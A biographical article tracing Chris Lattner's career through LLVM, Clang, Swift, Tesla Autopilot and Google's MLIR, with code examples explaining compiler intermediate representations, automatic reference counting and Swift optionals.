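# Chris Lattner: his career from LLVM to Modular and Qualcomm

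## LLVM and Clang: a compiler built from reusable parts, 2000–2013

Chris Lattner (born 1978) is an American software engineer who started LLVM, a set of compiler libraries beneath nearly all software on Apple's devices, and the Swift programming language. Lattner, in his online résumé *Chris Lattner*, lists his posts: research assistant at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (2000–2005); compiler engineer and later head of developer tools at Apple (June 2005–January 2017); vice president for Autopilot software at Tesla (January–June 2017); senior director at Google (August 2017–January 2020); president of engineering and product at the chip designer SiFive (January 2020–January 2022); and co-founder of the AI software company Modular (January 2022–August 2026). Since August 2026 he has been an executive vice president at Qualcomm, which bought Modular. (The résumé's heading for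 Apple ends in January 2016, but the entries under it run a year longer, right up to the Tesla job.)

### What a compiler does

A compiler translates source code written by people into instructions a processor can run. Most compilers work in three stages. The front end reads the source code, checks it for errors and builds a tree of its structure. The optimizer improves the code, for example by removing a repeated calculation. The back end chooses instructions for one kind of processor and decides which values go into its registers, the small number of fast storage slots on the chip. The compiler holds the program in an intermediate representation, or IR, between reading it and producing machine code.

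Sharing an IR lets compilers for different languages and processors reuse the same parts. If compilers share nothing, supporting M languages on N processors takes M×N compilers. If every front end produces the same IR and every back end accepts it, M front ends, N back ends and one optimizer are enough. For five languages and six processors, five front ends, six back ends and an optimizer replace thirty compilers. Adding a sixth language then requires only one more front end.

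Textbooks taught all this well before 2000. Lattner wrote in *LLVM*, his chapter for the 2011 book *The Architecture of Open Source Applications*, that hardly anyone had fully achieved it in practice. He identified three partial successes. The Java and .NET virtual machines accept a shared code format from dozens of languages, but they impose automatic memory management and a particular model of objects, which suit languages like C poorly. Other implementers translated their language into C and then used a C compiler, which made compilation slow and debugging difficult. GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, then the dominant open-source compiler, had many front ends and back ends, but they were all part of one large program.

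### The claim from Illinois

Lattner began LLVM in December 2000, in his first year as a graduate student, with his adviser Vikram Adve. In his 2011 chapter, he describes the idea as a set of reusable libraries with well-defined interfaces, built around one fully specified intermediate representation (IR).

Lattner's master's thesis, *LLVM* (2002), the earliest long account of the project, starts from the remark that "human patience is limited". Compilers that optimized a whole program at once produced fast programs, but took longer to run than developers would tolerate. Some of them worked on finished machine code, which had lost too much information about the program. Others saved the source-level tree until the final linking step, when the separately compiled files are joined, so a change to one file meant recompiling almost everything. Lattner proposed a low-level intermediate representation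 (IR) that kept high-level information about types. The compiler could then do much of its work file by file, optimize across the whole program at link time, and store a copy of the IR inside the executable. A monitor would profile the program as it ran on the user's machine and re-optimize it, leaving the most time-consuming work for when the computer was idle.

The emphasis on reusable parts came, to some degree, later. Lattner recalled, in an interview that Russell (2021) published as *Lessons from LLVM*, that the project started as a layer beneath the Java Virtual Machine and then turned to C. Adve, quoted by Moone (2013) in *Adve and Lattner Receive ACM Software System Award*, thought the main technical innovation was perhaps that LLVM allowed both ahead-of-time and run-time compilation for languages like C and Java. Until then, languages like C were compiled only ahead of time and languages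 like Java only at run time. All these accounts include the IR.

Lattner finished his doctorate in 2005. In his thesis, he described LLVM and its IR as a foundation for compilers in general and used them for research on pointers, which are references from one piece of data to another. A key part of this work was automatic pool allocation, which lets the compiler give a linked data structure its own region of memory. His paper with Adve on the technique won a best-paper award that year at PLDI, a leading programming-languages conference.

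By then LLVM was public. Version 1.0 came out in October 2003, with about 125,000 lines of code according to Lattner's 2025 slides, *LLVM's First 25 Years*. Bennett (2025), in *Measuring the Health of the LLVM Community*, counted 17 contributors to that release, one of whom had made 6,511 commits (recorded changes to the code). Bennett doesn't name that person, but it was probably Lattner. In his testimony, Adve called Lattner "single-handedly responsible" for the elegance of the architecture and credited him with much of the code.

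### An example, from C to IR to zero

Lattner's chapter opens its account of the IR with a C function that adds two whole numbers:

```
unsigned add1(unsigned a, unsigned b) {
  return a+b;
}
```

In LLVM IR, with one name changed for readability, this becomes:

```
define i32 @add1(i32 %a, i32 %b) {
  %sum = add i32 %a, %b
  ret i32 %sum
}
```

Here `i32` means a 32-bit integer, `ret` returns the result, and names that start with `%` are temporary values. The IR allows an unlimited number of temporary values, and the back end fits them into a real chip's registers. None of this code depends on the source having been C, so a front end for another language could produce the same addition.

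Now suppose the optimizer comes across this:

```
%d = sub i32 %a, %a
ret i32 %d
```

Few people write a−a on purpose, but code like it appears after other optimizations have substituted one value for another. The optimizer goes through the instructions in order. When it reaches a subtraction, it calls a small routine that tries a few identities: X−0 is X, X−X is 0, and (X×2)−X is X. The second identity matches here, so the routine returns the constant zero. The optimizer then replaces every use of `%d` with zero, leaving `ret i32 0`. If no identity had matched, the optimizer would have left the instruction unchanged.

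The check takes little computation because LLVM IR follows static single assignment, a rule that each temporary gets its value once, in one place. Two appearances of `%a` in the same calculation therefore stand for the same number, and the routine only has to compare the two operands. Lattner cautions that these identities need not hold for floating-point numbers, since infinity minus infinity, for example, is not zero.

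Because LLVM's intermediate representation (IR) is fully specified, someone writing a front end doesn't need to learn anything else about LLVM. The IR has equivalent forms as text, as a structure in memory and as a compact file, so a beginner can write a front end that prints text and feeds it to the optimizer. The optimizer consists of separate passes, each doing one job. As of LLVM 2.8, Clang, LLVM's own front end for C and related languages, ran 67 passes at its highest optimization setting and none at its lowest. Someone building a compiler for an image-processing language can take the handful of passes that help, add a few of their own, and leave the rest out of the finished product.

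### Why GCC could not be taken apart

GCC also had an optimizer and back ends, and far more people working on them. Lattner's chapter says that nobody could separate these parts from the rest of GCC to reuse them. Some of the reasons he gives are coding practices: global variables throughout the code, weakly enforced internal rules, and macros that tied each build of the compiler to one front end and one processor.

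Lattner thought GCC's layering was harder to fix. The back end read the front end's source-level tree to produce debugging information, which lets a programmer match machine code to source lines, and front ends built data structures that belonged to the back end. GCC had a middle representation, GIMPLE, but as of version 4.5 it still pointed back into the source-level tree, and GCC could not write the whole program out as text and read it in again. Anyone writing a new front end therefore had to know three sets of internals. People who wanted only GCC's C++ parser, for example to build a tool that renames a function throughout a program, had to run the entire compiler and have it emit XML, or inject their own code into it.

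This description of GCC is specific, but it comes from a competitor. In the same chapter, Lattner concedes that GCC was successful, relatively well designed and slowly getting cleaner. He had tried to join the GCC project in 2005.

### The offer to GCC

In May 2003, Lattner presented a paper on LLVM, "Architecture For a Next-Generation GCC", at the GCC developers' first summit. On 19 November 2005, five months into his job at Apple, he sent their mailing list his *LLVM/GCC Integration Proposal*. It described a version of GCC 4 that kept GCC's front ends but could switch to LLVM's optimizer and code generator. About 4,000 lines of C++ translated GIMPLE into LLVM IR. With the LLVM option off, GCC worked exactly as before. On the PowerPC chips then in Apple's computers, he reported, compile times and the speed of the resulting code were both comparable to those of unmodified GCC. The new version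 still lacked debugging information and support for assembly code written inside C programs, both of which he thought it needed to be truly useful.

The proposal competed with two others then before GCC's developers, one to optimize at link time and one to rewrite the code generator. Lattner argued that fixing LLVM's gaps would take less work than building all of that from scratch. He also answered a basic objection to a shared IR, that a low-level representation discards information from the source code. The rival link-time plan would have kept much more of that information through to the linker. Lattner replied that such an optimizer has to understand every language's details and be extended for each new one, a long-standing problem with universal compilers. LLVM, he said, would add high-level information only where an optimization needed it. The limits of this approach later pushed him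 towards MLIR.

Lattner wrote that his patch to GCC would carry the GPL, GCC's licence, and that Apple would assign the patch's copyright to the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the body behind GCC. LLVM itself had a permissive licence, and its copyright would not be assigned to the FSF at first. But if people were "seriously in favor" of LLVM as a long-term part of GCC, he personally believed the LLVM community would agree to assign that copyright too.

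The GCC developer Diego Novillo answered on 22 November. Adopting LLVM looked to him like starting from scratch, and GCC had too few people for "a multi-year tangent". LLVM lacked debugging information and vectorization, the conversion of loops into instructions that handle several numbers at once. The missing copyright assignment was also a problem, and C++ was a smaller one. Novillo would have been delighted to use C++, but others in the project wanted to stay with C. Another participant disputed most of this in a reply on the GCC mailing list, *Re: Thoughts on LLVM and LTO* (2005). He saw no reason to turn down work that Apple was willing to pay for, and guessed that LLVM would produce something usable sooner than the in-house plan, so long as GCC kept its existing back end. He worried more about control than copyright, because only Lattner knew LLVM well, and GCC might have to give him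 blanket authority to approve changes to it.

The merger never happened. Lattner wrote in his 2025 slides that "GCC / FSF decided they weren't interested". Richard Stallman, the FSF's founder and then its president, does not remember any such decision. The offer came up in February 2015 in a thread about patches for the Emacs text editor, and over two days Stallman reversed his view of it.

Stallman's argument began with copyleft, the principle behind the GPL that anyone who distributes a modified version of a program must pass on its source code under the same terms. LLVM's licence has no such condition, so a company may build a closed compiler on it. In *Re: Contributing LLVM.org patches to gud.el*, Stallman (2015) argued on 8 February that GCC gave all sorts of companies a reason to work on a compiler that always left its users free. Replacing most of GCC with non-copyleft code would have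 removed that reason, he wrote, so even the merger proposed in 2005 would have served Apple's purpose. Then somebody pointed him to Lattner's sentence about assigning LLVM's copyright to the FSF. "I am stunned to see that we had this offer," Stallman wrote on 9 February. He wished he had known about it and, with hindsight, that the FSF had accepted it. He changed his mind because the FSF, as copyright owner, could have released LLVM under the GPL.

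The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. GCC's developers discussed the proposal publicly, and Novillo was still listing copyright as an obstacle three days after Lattner had suggested a way round it. The proposal could well have stalled on the mailing list without ever reaching Stallman. If so, Lattner's line is fair about GCC but overstates the FSF's role.

The record since then is mixed on Stallman's larger argument. Companies kept working on an open compiler even though no licence obliged them to share. Bennett found contributors from 70 corporate domains in LLVM's release 20, up from two in release 1.0. But any of these companies can also ship a closed version, which was Stallman's point. He also said the patent terms in version 3 of the GPL caused Apple's hostility. As he noted, those terms came after 2005, so they cannot explain why Apple hired Lattner, but they may have influenced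 what Apple did later.

LLVM kept a permissive licence. Bradbury (2026) reported in November, in *LLVM Weekly #673*, that a long effort to move it to the Apache 2.0 licence, with an LLVM-specific exception, had reached its endpoint, although 0.5% still lacked explicit agreement. The project had to ask its past contributors one by one, whereas a single copyright owner, as the FSF would have been, could have changed the licence by itself.

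### From a trial year to the end of GCC at Apple

Lattner is the main source for what happened inside Apple. By his account in Russell's interview, an Apple engineer who had been using LLVM recommended it to a vice president when managers were frustrated with GCC's progress. The vice president hired Lattner and gave him "a year or so" to show that the idea wasn't bad. If it failed, Apple could put him to work on GCC. A couple of weeks after he started, an experienced colleague told him "nothing's ever going to replace GCC, you're wasting your time," pointing out that GCC had twenty years and hundreds of people behind it.

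Apple first used LLVM for OpenGL, a standard interface for drawing graphics. Its OpenGL team had relied on hand-written just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs. Apple was moving from PowerPC to Intel chips and to 64-bit machines, and each move required more work on these compilers. LLVM already had back ends for both chip families and could compile just in time, which GCC had never been designed to do.

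The date of that first release is uncertain. According to Russell's article, pieces of LLVM shipped in "10.4 Tiger", with 2007 given in brackets. But Mac OS X 10.4 came out in April 2005, before Lattner joined Apple, and the 2007 release was 10.5 Leopard. Either the version or the year is wrong, unless a later Tiger update included the code. Lattner's résumé lists the OpenGL work under June 2005 to December 2006, and he gave a talk on LLVM in OpenGL in May 2007, so the work dates from his first two years at Apple.

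LLVM moved into ordinary compilation through llvm-gcc, a hybrid that joined GCC's front end to LLVM's optimizer and back end, much as Lattner had proposed to the GCC list. Apple shipped it to outside developers in version 3.1 of Xcode, its package of programming tools. To replace GCC's front end, Lattner's team wrote a new one, Clang, which compiles C, C++ and Objective-C, the language in which developers then wrote most Mac applications. Lattner writes that he designed Clang and began the work between December 2006 and July 2008; his colleague Steve Naroff presented it to LLVM's developers in 2007. It was first used for OpenCL, a language for running general calculations on graphics chips. Clang was ready for production use with C and Objective-C by about September 2009, and a preview of C++ support followed in June 2010.

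Clang's selling points were fast compilation and clearer error messages, but its parser could also be reused outside the compiler. Apple built it into the Xcode 4 editor, where the same code that compiled a program also coloured its text, completed half-typed names, flagged mistakes as the programmer typed and offered corrections. GCC's structure had made such tools awkward to build.

Apple removed GCC from Xcode in two steps. Xcode 4.2, in 2011, was the first version in which every compiler used LLVM. It dropped GCC 4.2 but kept llvm-gcc, a hybrid with GCC's front end. Xcode 5, in 2013, removed the remaining support for GCC and its companion debugger, GDB. Lattner says the move to 64-bit ARM chips for the iPhone 5s largely drove that change. Elsewhere in his résumé, he describes GCC as "long gone" by Mac OS X 10.8 and iOS 6, which came before Xcode 5, but there he means the compiler Apple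 used to build its own operating systems. Lattner is the only source for the version numbers. Moone, a friendly source writing for the University of Illinois in April 2013, also called LLVM the primary compiler for all Apple products, so the colleague's prediction had failed after about eight years.

### Honours and reach

Three awards from the computing profession followed. In 2010 LLVM received the Programming Languages Software Award from SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The $2,500 prize recognises software with a significant impact on "programming language research, implementations, and tools". In April 2013 ACM announced that its Software System Award for 2012 would go to Adve, Lattner and Evan Cheng, an Apple engineer who had presented LLVM's code generator to its developers in 2007. ACM praised the technology's openness and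 its "clean, flexible design and easy-to-use programming interfaces". The university's only earlier winner was Mosaic, the first popular web browser, in 1995. In 2014 "LLVM: A Compilation Framework for Lifelong Program Analysis & Transformation", by Lattner and Adve, won the test-of-time award of the code-generation conference CGO as the most influential paper of its 2004 meeting.

Adve told Moone that the most they had hoped for was adoption by a few companies and somewhat wider use in research. In an abstract for *Communications of the ACM*'s *Special Issue* (2025) on federal research funding, he wrote that few software systems are now used as widely. By his account, nearly all software on Apple's iOS devices depends on LLVM, as does important software on Android, in cloud computing, on game consoles and supercomputers and, increasingly, in AI. The full survey appeared in July 2026, according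 to Lattner's résumé. It argues for public funding, which paid for the original research, so its account of LLVM's reach may be generous. But other evidence also points to wide use. The University of Illinois, in *The LLVM Compiler Infrastructure* (2025), adds Nvidia's graphics chips and Google services. *LLVM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can repair faults in LLVM, drew on a project with nearly 100,000 reported issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. Bennett counted 1,571 contributors to release 20, in 2025. The most active made 767 commits, about an eighth as many as one person had made for version 1.0.

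## Swift at Apple and five months at Tesla, 2010–2017

By the summer of 2010 Clang could compile C++, and Lattner had spent several years implementing languages that other people had designed. He thought he could design a nicer one. Developers then wrote nearly all iPhone apps in Objective-C, which adds objects to C, and replacing it would mean asking them to learn a new language. For nearly four years Apple improved Objective-C in public while Lattner, and later a growing team, worked on a replacement in secret.

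### Improving Objective-C: automatic reference counting

The best argument for keeping Objective-C was automatic reference counting (ARC), which Apple presented to developers in June 2011. Objective-C programs have to free each object's memory once nothing needs the object, so every object has a count of the references keeping it in memory. Programmers used to call `retain` to add one to the count and `release` to subtract one, and the program freed the object when the count reached zero. A missing `release` left the memory occupied, while an extra one freed an object that other code still used, and the program could crash when that code next accessed it.

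ARC makes the compiler write these calls. Here is a simplified version of an example in Apple's *Transitioning to ARC Release Notes*:

```
NSString *old = [person lastName];
[person setLastName:@"Lopez"];
NSLog(@"The name was %@", old);
```

Suppose `person` holds the only counted reference to the old name, so the count is 1. The second line gives `person` a new name and releases the old one. If nothing else changes the count, it drops to 0, the program frees the old name, and the third line reads memory that may contain anything. Under ARC, the compiler adds a `retain` after the first line, because `old` also refers to the name, and a `release` after the third. The count then goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and reaches 0 only after the message has printed.

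The compiler also has to know which method must release an object that one method passes to another. Objective-C programmers followed a naming convention in which a method whose name starts with `new` or `copy`, for instance, gives its caller an object to release, and most other methods don't. Apple's existing static analyzer, a tool that looks for bugs without running the program, had shown that the convention was reliable. But Lattner explained in a 2011 talk with Beard and McCall, *Introducing Automatic Reference Counting*, that the analyzer sometimes reported leaks that didn't exist. A programmer can ignore a false alarm, but in ARC the same mistake would insert a wrong `release` and crash the app. ARC therefore banned some code that the compiler couldn't reason about with certainty, such as object pointers inside C structures, and stopped programmers from calling `retain` and `release`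 themselves.

The compiler inserts calls to special functions such as `objc_retain()`. InformIT's *Automatic Reference Counting in Objective-C, Part 2* explains that the optimizer can recognise these more easily than ordinary method calls. It can then remove pairs that cancel out. Because ARC kept the old counting scheme, converted and unconverted files worked together in one app. Clang's technical specification, *Objective-C Automatic Reference Counting (ARC)*, explains that this compatibility was required because Apple couldn't make everyone recompile their code.

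The main alternative was garbage collection, in which a running program periodically searches its memory for objects that nothing can reach. Objective-C had a garbage collector, but Lattner thought it had numerous problems. He preferred ARC because it frees objects at a predictable moment. He conceded that counting takes time and that ARC can't free objects that refer to each other in a circle. If a parent object points to its child and the child points back, neither count reaches zero, so the programmer has to mark one of the references as weak, which excludes it from the count. Lattner argued that garbage collectors also add work to a running program, though in 2017 he still considered the performance question open.

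### The case for a new language

ARC did not change the C part of Objective-C. In Accidental Tech Podcast's *Episode 205* (2017), recorded the week after he announced he was leaving Apple, Lattner said his colleagues had kept asking why they shouldn't just go on improving Objective-C. He answered that C lets a program read variables it never set, run past the end of an array and follow pointers to freed memory. Apple couldn't add rules about pointer lifetimes without breaking existing code, and removing C's arrays would make some programs unacceptably slow. So a new language was worth the disruption only if it was memory safe, meaning it ruled out these errors, and still fast.

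Doug Gregor, another of Swift's designers, gives the same reason in *Swift (with Doug Gregor)*, saying they had to start over because there was no way to fix C's lack of memory safety. Both men built Swift, so neither is neutral, but anyone can check that C has the flaws they describe.

Swift also catches errors that have nothing to do with memory. Suppose a program has a table of ages that contains Ana but not Ben, and it needs to know how old Ben will be next year:

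```
// Objective-C
NSDictionary *ages = @{@"Ana": @31};
int next = [ages[@"Ben"] intValue] + 1;   // gives 1

// Swift
let ages = ["Ana": 31]
let age = ages["Ben"]        // an Int?, which may be empty
let next = age + 1           // the compiler rejects this line
if let known = age {
  print(known + 1)           // runs only if there is an age
}
```

In Objective-C, looking up Ben returns `nil`, the value for "nothing here". Asking `nil` for its number gives 0, so the program continues and calculates that Ben will be one year old. In Swift, the lookup returns an optional, a type that holds either a number or nothing. The compiler won't allow arithmetic on an optional until the code handles the empty case. Programmers can override the check by writing `age!`, but the program then stops if the value is missing. A Swift program can still crash this way, but it is less likely to continue with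 a wrong answer.

These checks can be tedious. In the podcast transcript *Chris Lattner on the origins of Swift* (2019), the developer John Sundell recalled that reading a data file had taken a few careless lines in Objective-C but took a "big pyramid" of checks in early Swift. A frameworks team at Apple later designed Codable, a feature that made most of that code unnecessary. Lattner's general defence was that developers recover the time they spend on optionals by debugging less.

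Developers could adopt Swift without rewriting a whole app. On Apple's platforms, Swift uses the Objective-C runtime, the library that creates objects and finds their methods while a program runs. The Swift compiler also uses Clang to read the declarations in Objective-C code, so a Swift file can call Apple's existing frameworks directly, and Objective-C files can call Swift classes exposed to them. Both languages count references in the same way, which lets objects pass between them. Marco Arment, one of the podcast's hosts, had written one extension of his app Overcast in Swift and left most of the rest in Objective-C. *Incremental memory safety in an established software stack*, a 2025 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, described Swift as designed specifically for this kind of transition.

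### From "Shiny" to a team of hundreds

*Chris Lattner's Homepage* dates the start of Swift to July 2010. Lattner worked on it on nights and weekends. Bertrand Serlet, then head of software at Apple, stayed late to discuss it with him at a whiteboard, and another engineer, Dave Zarzycki, joined some of the early conversations. They called the language "Shiny", and its files ended in `.shiny`.

Lattner traces ARC to these conversations. Greg Parker, who was there, corrected him in a footnote to the 2019 transcript, writing that the implementation of ARC predates Swift but that the idea of a new language helped persuade management to fund its completion. Other improvements to Objective-C helped Swift more directly. Modules, a faster way of importing frameworks, later let Swift code load Apple's frameworks with one line. A shorter syntax for lists and dictionaries took little effort, pleased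 developers and, Lattner said, gave his team more time.

Around April 2011, management let Lattner bring in more people. Their feedback was harsh, and he thought they were right, because the language "was terrible at the time". Gregor designed the generics system, which lets programmers write a function once and use it with many types. Lattner has said he lacked the expertise to do this himself. John McCall added code generation to the compiler, which until then could only parse. Ted Kremenek, who had built most of Clang's first static analyzer, joined at the same time and later managed the team. Joe Groff was another of the main designers. Craig Federighi, who took over Serlet's job in 2011, argued over details such as keywords and pushed for Objective-C frameworks to look natural in Swift. Apple's technical writers sat in on the weekly design meetings so the team would notice early if a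 feature was awkward to explain.

In January 2013 Lattner took charge of Apple's Developer Tools department, which had about 200 people and was responsible for Xcode and the performance tool Instruments as well as compilers. He later called Swift "a really tiny slice" of that job. Another of his projects was bitcode, a form of LLVM's intermediate representation. Apple required it in every Apple Watch app from 2015 so that Apple itself could recompile apps for newer chips. Lattner credits bitcode with making the Watch's change of processor three years later seamless. Apple dropped the requirement in 2022.

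Apple's executives committed to Swift after the company's developer conference in June 2013. Most of the tools department learned of it only then and started building the debugger, the editor support and Playgrounds, which run code as the programmer types. Federighi announced Swift at the next conference, on 2 June 2014, as "Objective-C without the C". Lattner thought that description was right for that audience but had mixed feelings, since he wanted a language for everything from firmware to scripts.

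Version 1.0 came out that September without a system for handling errors, which the team hadn't had time to finish. Lattner waited until after Swift 2 to release the source code, on 3 December 2015, because he didn't want to spend his time explaining which missing parts were deliberate. Swift already had about a million users, by his estimate, and received hundreds of patches on the first day, whereas Clang had attracted perhaps one new contributor a month in its early days. Apple also let anyone propose changes to the language on a public mailing list, and a small core team decided which to accept.

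### Complaints, and where Swift stands

Swift's early users had to keep rewriting their code. In January 2017 one of them accused the team of deciding "to break this programming language every year or so" (Pratt, 2017, *Update on the Swift Project Lead*). He was roughly right, since Swift 3, released four months earlier, had changed how programmers wrote most method calls. Lattner defended the changes by saying that Apple had warned in advance that version 1 code might not compile later, and that this freedom let the team launch an imperfect language and learn from its use. In *Chris Lattner on the Realm WWDC 2017 Swift panel* (2017), he added that a language needs wide public debate before anyone fixes its design.

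Halfway through Swift 3, the team made compatibility with existing source code its priority. That delayed a stable binary interface, the set of conventions that lets separately compiled code work together. Without one, Apple couldn't build Swift into its operating systems, so every app included its own copy of Swift's support library. The stable interface arrived with Swift 5 in March 2019. Swift 5 could still compile Swift 4 code, so by then the yearly breaking changes had largely ended.

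Slow compilation has lasted longer, and the type checker is one cause. Programmers can leave out most types in Swift, and the compiler infers them. In `1 + 2.5`, it must pick a definition of `+` and a type for each number so that everything fits. `+` has many definitions, and a line with four operators and ten candidates for each has up to 10,000 combinations. The compiler rules most of them out early, but on some simple-looking lines it stops with an error message suggesting that the programmer split the expression. Writing the types out usually helps. In 2017 Lattner said that Kremenek put faster compilation and better error messages ahead of the binary interface, and that he agreed with those priorities. Compile times were still listed as ongoing work for Swift 6.1 in 2025.

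Lattner never claimed that Swift was simple. In 2017 he defended its complexity by pointing to "progressive disclosure", which lets a beginner start with a single `print` line and never have to learn the features meant for experts. He was fairly confident then that new features wouldn't spoil this. By 2022 he was writing that design principles he cared about, such as "simple things that compose", no longer seemed to be in vogue. A critic's blog post, *Apple is Killing Swift* (2026), blames SwiftUI, Apple's 2019 toolkit for building app interfaces. It argues that Apple added special syntax to the whole language to make SwiftUI code look tidier, and that it finished SwiftUI by putting off better support for concurrency, or running several tasks at once. That is one person's opinion, but concurrency did arrive later than Lattner expected. He published a plan for it in January 2017 and guessed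 that the first parts would ship in Swift 5. They shipped in Swift 5.5, in September 2021.

In 2010 Apple had to decide whether to replace Objective-C, and Swift has since become the main language for its platforms. Version 6.4 came out in September 2026, and Swift also runs on Linux, Windows and Android. In 2017 Lattner hoped Swift would become more popular than Java and Python, but it hasn't. He had already seen an obstacle to this, which was that Linux developers thought of Swift as an Apple language and didn't look at it.

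### Leaving Apple, then the core team

On 10 January 2017 Lattner announced that he would leave Apple later that month and that Kremenek would lead the Swift project. In *Update on the Swift Project Lead*, Lattner (2017) wrote that Kremenek had been running the team for quite some time and that people had wrongly given Lattner the credit. On the podcast he called Kremenek the "stable rudder" and said that he himself tended to introduce chaos by pushing people towards whatever excited him. The only reason he gave for leaving was that he wanted another hard technical problem. He kept his seat on the core team, which made him its first member from outside Apple, as Swift Weekly's *Issue 52* pointed out.

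Lattner stopped attending core team meetings in the summer of 2021. This became public in February 2022, when Kremenek wrote in a forum thread, *Core team to form language workgroup*, that Lattner had taken a break and then decided to focus on other projects. Kremenek called working with him one of the greatest privileges of his life. Lattner replied that this was right, but that the root cause was a "toxic environment" in the team's meetings. He wrote that he had taken his break after being "insulted and yelled at over WebEx", not for the first time and by more than one person. By his account, when he raised it with the project's leaders that autumn, they made excuses and showed no intention of acting, though they assured him they wanted things to be better for others. He also complained that the team had accepted proposals without addressing his formal comments on them.

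Nobody on the core team answered the accusation in that thread, so the only account of the meetings is Lattner's. He also complained that Apple's engineers had usually gone a long way with a design, and become attached to it, before outsiders saw it. The blogger Michael Tsai, in *Why Lattner Left the Swift Core Team*, concluded that nobody outside Apple could lead a language whose design had to serve Apple's private plans. The project's rules are consistent with that conclusion. According to *Evolving the Swift Workgroups*, the project lead appoints the core team and settles its disagreements, and the lead, Kremenek, was an Apple manager. Kremenek did respond to the wider complaint about participation. In *Announcing the Language Workgroup*, he set out a new structure in which a separate group, open to more community members, would handle changes to the language. Lattner had called the idea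 promising.

### Tesla

Lattner ran the software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, from 30 January to 20 June 2017. He arrived while Tesla was switching Autopilot to new hardware. Older cars, with what Tesla called Hardware 1, relied mainly on the supplier Mobileye to interpret camera images. Hardware 2 used a vision system that Tesla had developed itself, but its first software could do much less and worked on highways only up to 45 miles per hour.

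Nearly everything known about Lattner's work at Tesla comes from his résumé. He writes that his team shipped seven major releases in under five months and brought Hardware 2 "to effectively parity" with the older system. The additions included steering at high speed and on local roads, automatic lane changes, parking and emergency braking. He also says he pushed through a major rewrite of the vision system's neural network, built tools for collecting images and video from customers' cars, and increased the team by more than half. The parity claim is his own judgement, and some of these features must have been under way before he arrived.

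When he left, Lattner wrote on Twitter that Tesla had turned out not to be a good fit for him, and Tesla said that he hadn't been the right fit for the company. Neither gave details. The same day, Tesla confirmed that it had hired the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to lead its work on Autopilot vision.

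## Google and SiFive: one compiler toolkit for many chips, 2017–2022

Lattner joined Google in August 2017, two months after leaving Tesla, to run the infrastructure team for TensorFlow, Google's framework for building and training machine-learning models. His team had to get the same models running on ordinary processors, graphics chips, phones and Google's own AI chips. LLVM had handled a similar problem, supporting many languages on many processors, with a single intermediate representation (IR). Lattner decided that one IR couldn't cover machine learning and that compiler writers needed a toolkit for building their own IRs.

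### Accelerators and TensorFlow's many compilers

An accelerator is a chip built for a narrow kind of computation. Machine-learning models spend most of their time multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, so a chip designer can leave out much of an ordinary processor's general-purpose circuitry and use the space for multipliers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were designed to draw images but are also good at this work. Google designed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) for machine learning from the start. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a two-dimensional matrix.

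Each kind of accelerator has its own instructions and memory arrangement, so each needs a compiler designed for it. In *MLIR Primer*, Lattner (2019) noted that these chips were already in use from mobile devices to data centres, which put great pressure on compilers.

In his résumé, Lattner writes that he drove the work of getting TensorFlow running on TPUs, turning the software into a product and helping to launch it for Google Cloud customers. The effort involved TensorFlow, cloud and hardware teams, and he is the main source for his part in it. Google engineers had already built XLA, the compiler that produces TPU programs, and one of them, David Majnemer, presented it to LLVM's developers months before Lattner arrived.

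TensorFlow had too many compilers by then. It held models as graphs of operations, XLA used a different kind of graph, and TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones, was a separate framework with converters in both directions. In a 2021 interview with Hal Finkel of the US Department of Energy, which Russell reported, Lattner said there were "seven or eight different IRs" (intermediate representations) and that nobody had designed them as compiler IRs. The teams had trouble talking to each other because they didn't realise they were working on the same problems. *MLIR* (Lattner, Amini and colleagues, 2020) lists the results for users as poor error messages, failures in unusual cases, unpredictable speed and difficulty supporting new chips.

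### What LLVM couldn't do

LLVM was the obvious candidate to replace all this, but Lattner called himself its biggest critic. In the 2021 interview he complained that LLVM can't spread its own work across several processor cores. It is also weak at restructuring loops, at automatically making programs run in parallel and at supporting OpenMP, a standard way for programmers to mark parallel code. It is slow at compiling languages that use it in ways he hadn't planned for, such as Rust, whose compiler generates huge amounts of specialised code. It offers little help with tensors, with splitting a computation across a cluster of machines, or with designing hardware.

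He blamed many of these weaknesses on LLVM's "C-with-vectors view of the world". LLVM IR describes additions, memory addresses and jumps. A loop becomes a jump back to an earlier instruction, and a matrix multiplication becomes several such loops, so an optimizer that needs information about the matrices has to reconstruct them. In 2005 Lattner had told GCC's developers that LLVM would add such high-level information only where an optimization needed it. By 2020 he and his co-authors were using the word "fragile" to describe attempts to recover structure that the compiler had discarded.

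Lattner had already changed his mind about LLVM IR because of Swift, whose compiler produces its own higher-level IR before LLVM IR. He said in his 2025 slides that this showed LLVM IR was not enough. The developers of Rust, Julia and Fortran compilers had also built their own IRs, each rewriting much of the same machinery.

By Lattner's account, his manager Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, agreed that Google had a compiler problem and suggested that he build a new compiler. Lattner and four colleagues spent days at a whiteboard. Six people wrote the original specification in June 2018, and Tatiana Shpeisman presented the project with Lattner at an LLVM meeting in April 2019. They called it MLIR, for Multi-Level Intermediate Representation. Google gave the code to the LLVM Foundation, the non-profit body behind LLVM. Lattner wrote the 2020 paper with Mehdi Amini, Uday Bondhugula,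 Albert Cohen, Andy Davis, Jacques Pienaar, River Riddle, Shpeisman, Nicolas Vasilache and Oleksandr Zinenko. His co-authors all worked at Google except Bondhugula, who was at the Indian Institute of Science. Lattner had left for SiFive by the time the paper came out.

### How MLIR works

MLIR represents everything as operations. An operation has a name, takes values and produces values. It can also carry facts fixed at compile time, such as the step of a loop, and it can contain other operations. Loops and functions are both operations that contain their bodies. MLIR has no fixed list of operations, so compiler writers define the ones they need.

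They group these into dialects, which are named sets of operations and types, each for one level of detail or one field. An operation's full name starts with its dialect, so `affine.for` is the `for` operation in the `affine` dialect, which describes loops. A program can mix dialects, so a compiler can translate one part into machine-like operations while another part still uses whole-tensor operations.

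Lowering means translating code from a more abstract dialect to a less abstract one, and MLIR compilers do it in small steps. Each step discards some of the code's structure, but only after the compiler has made the optimizations that need it.

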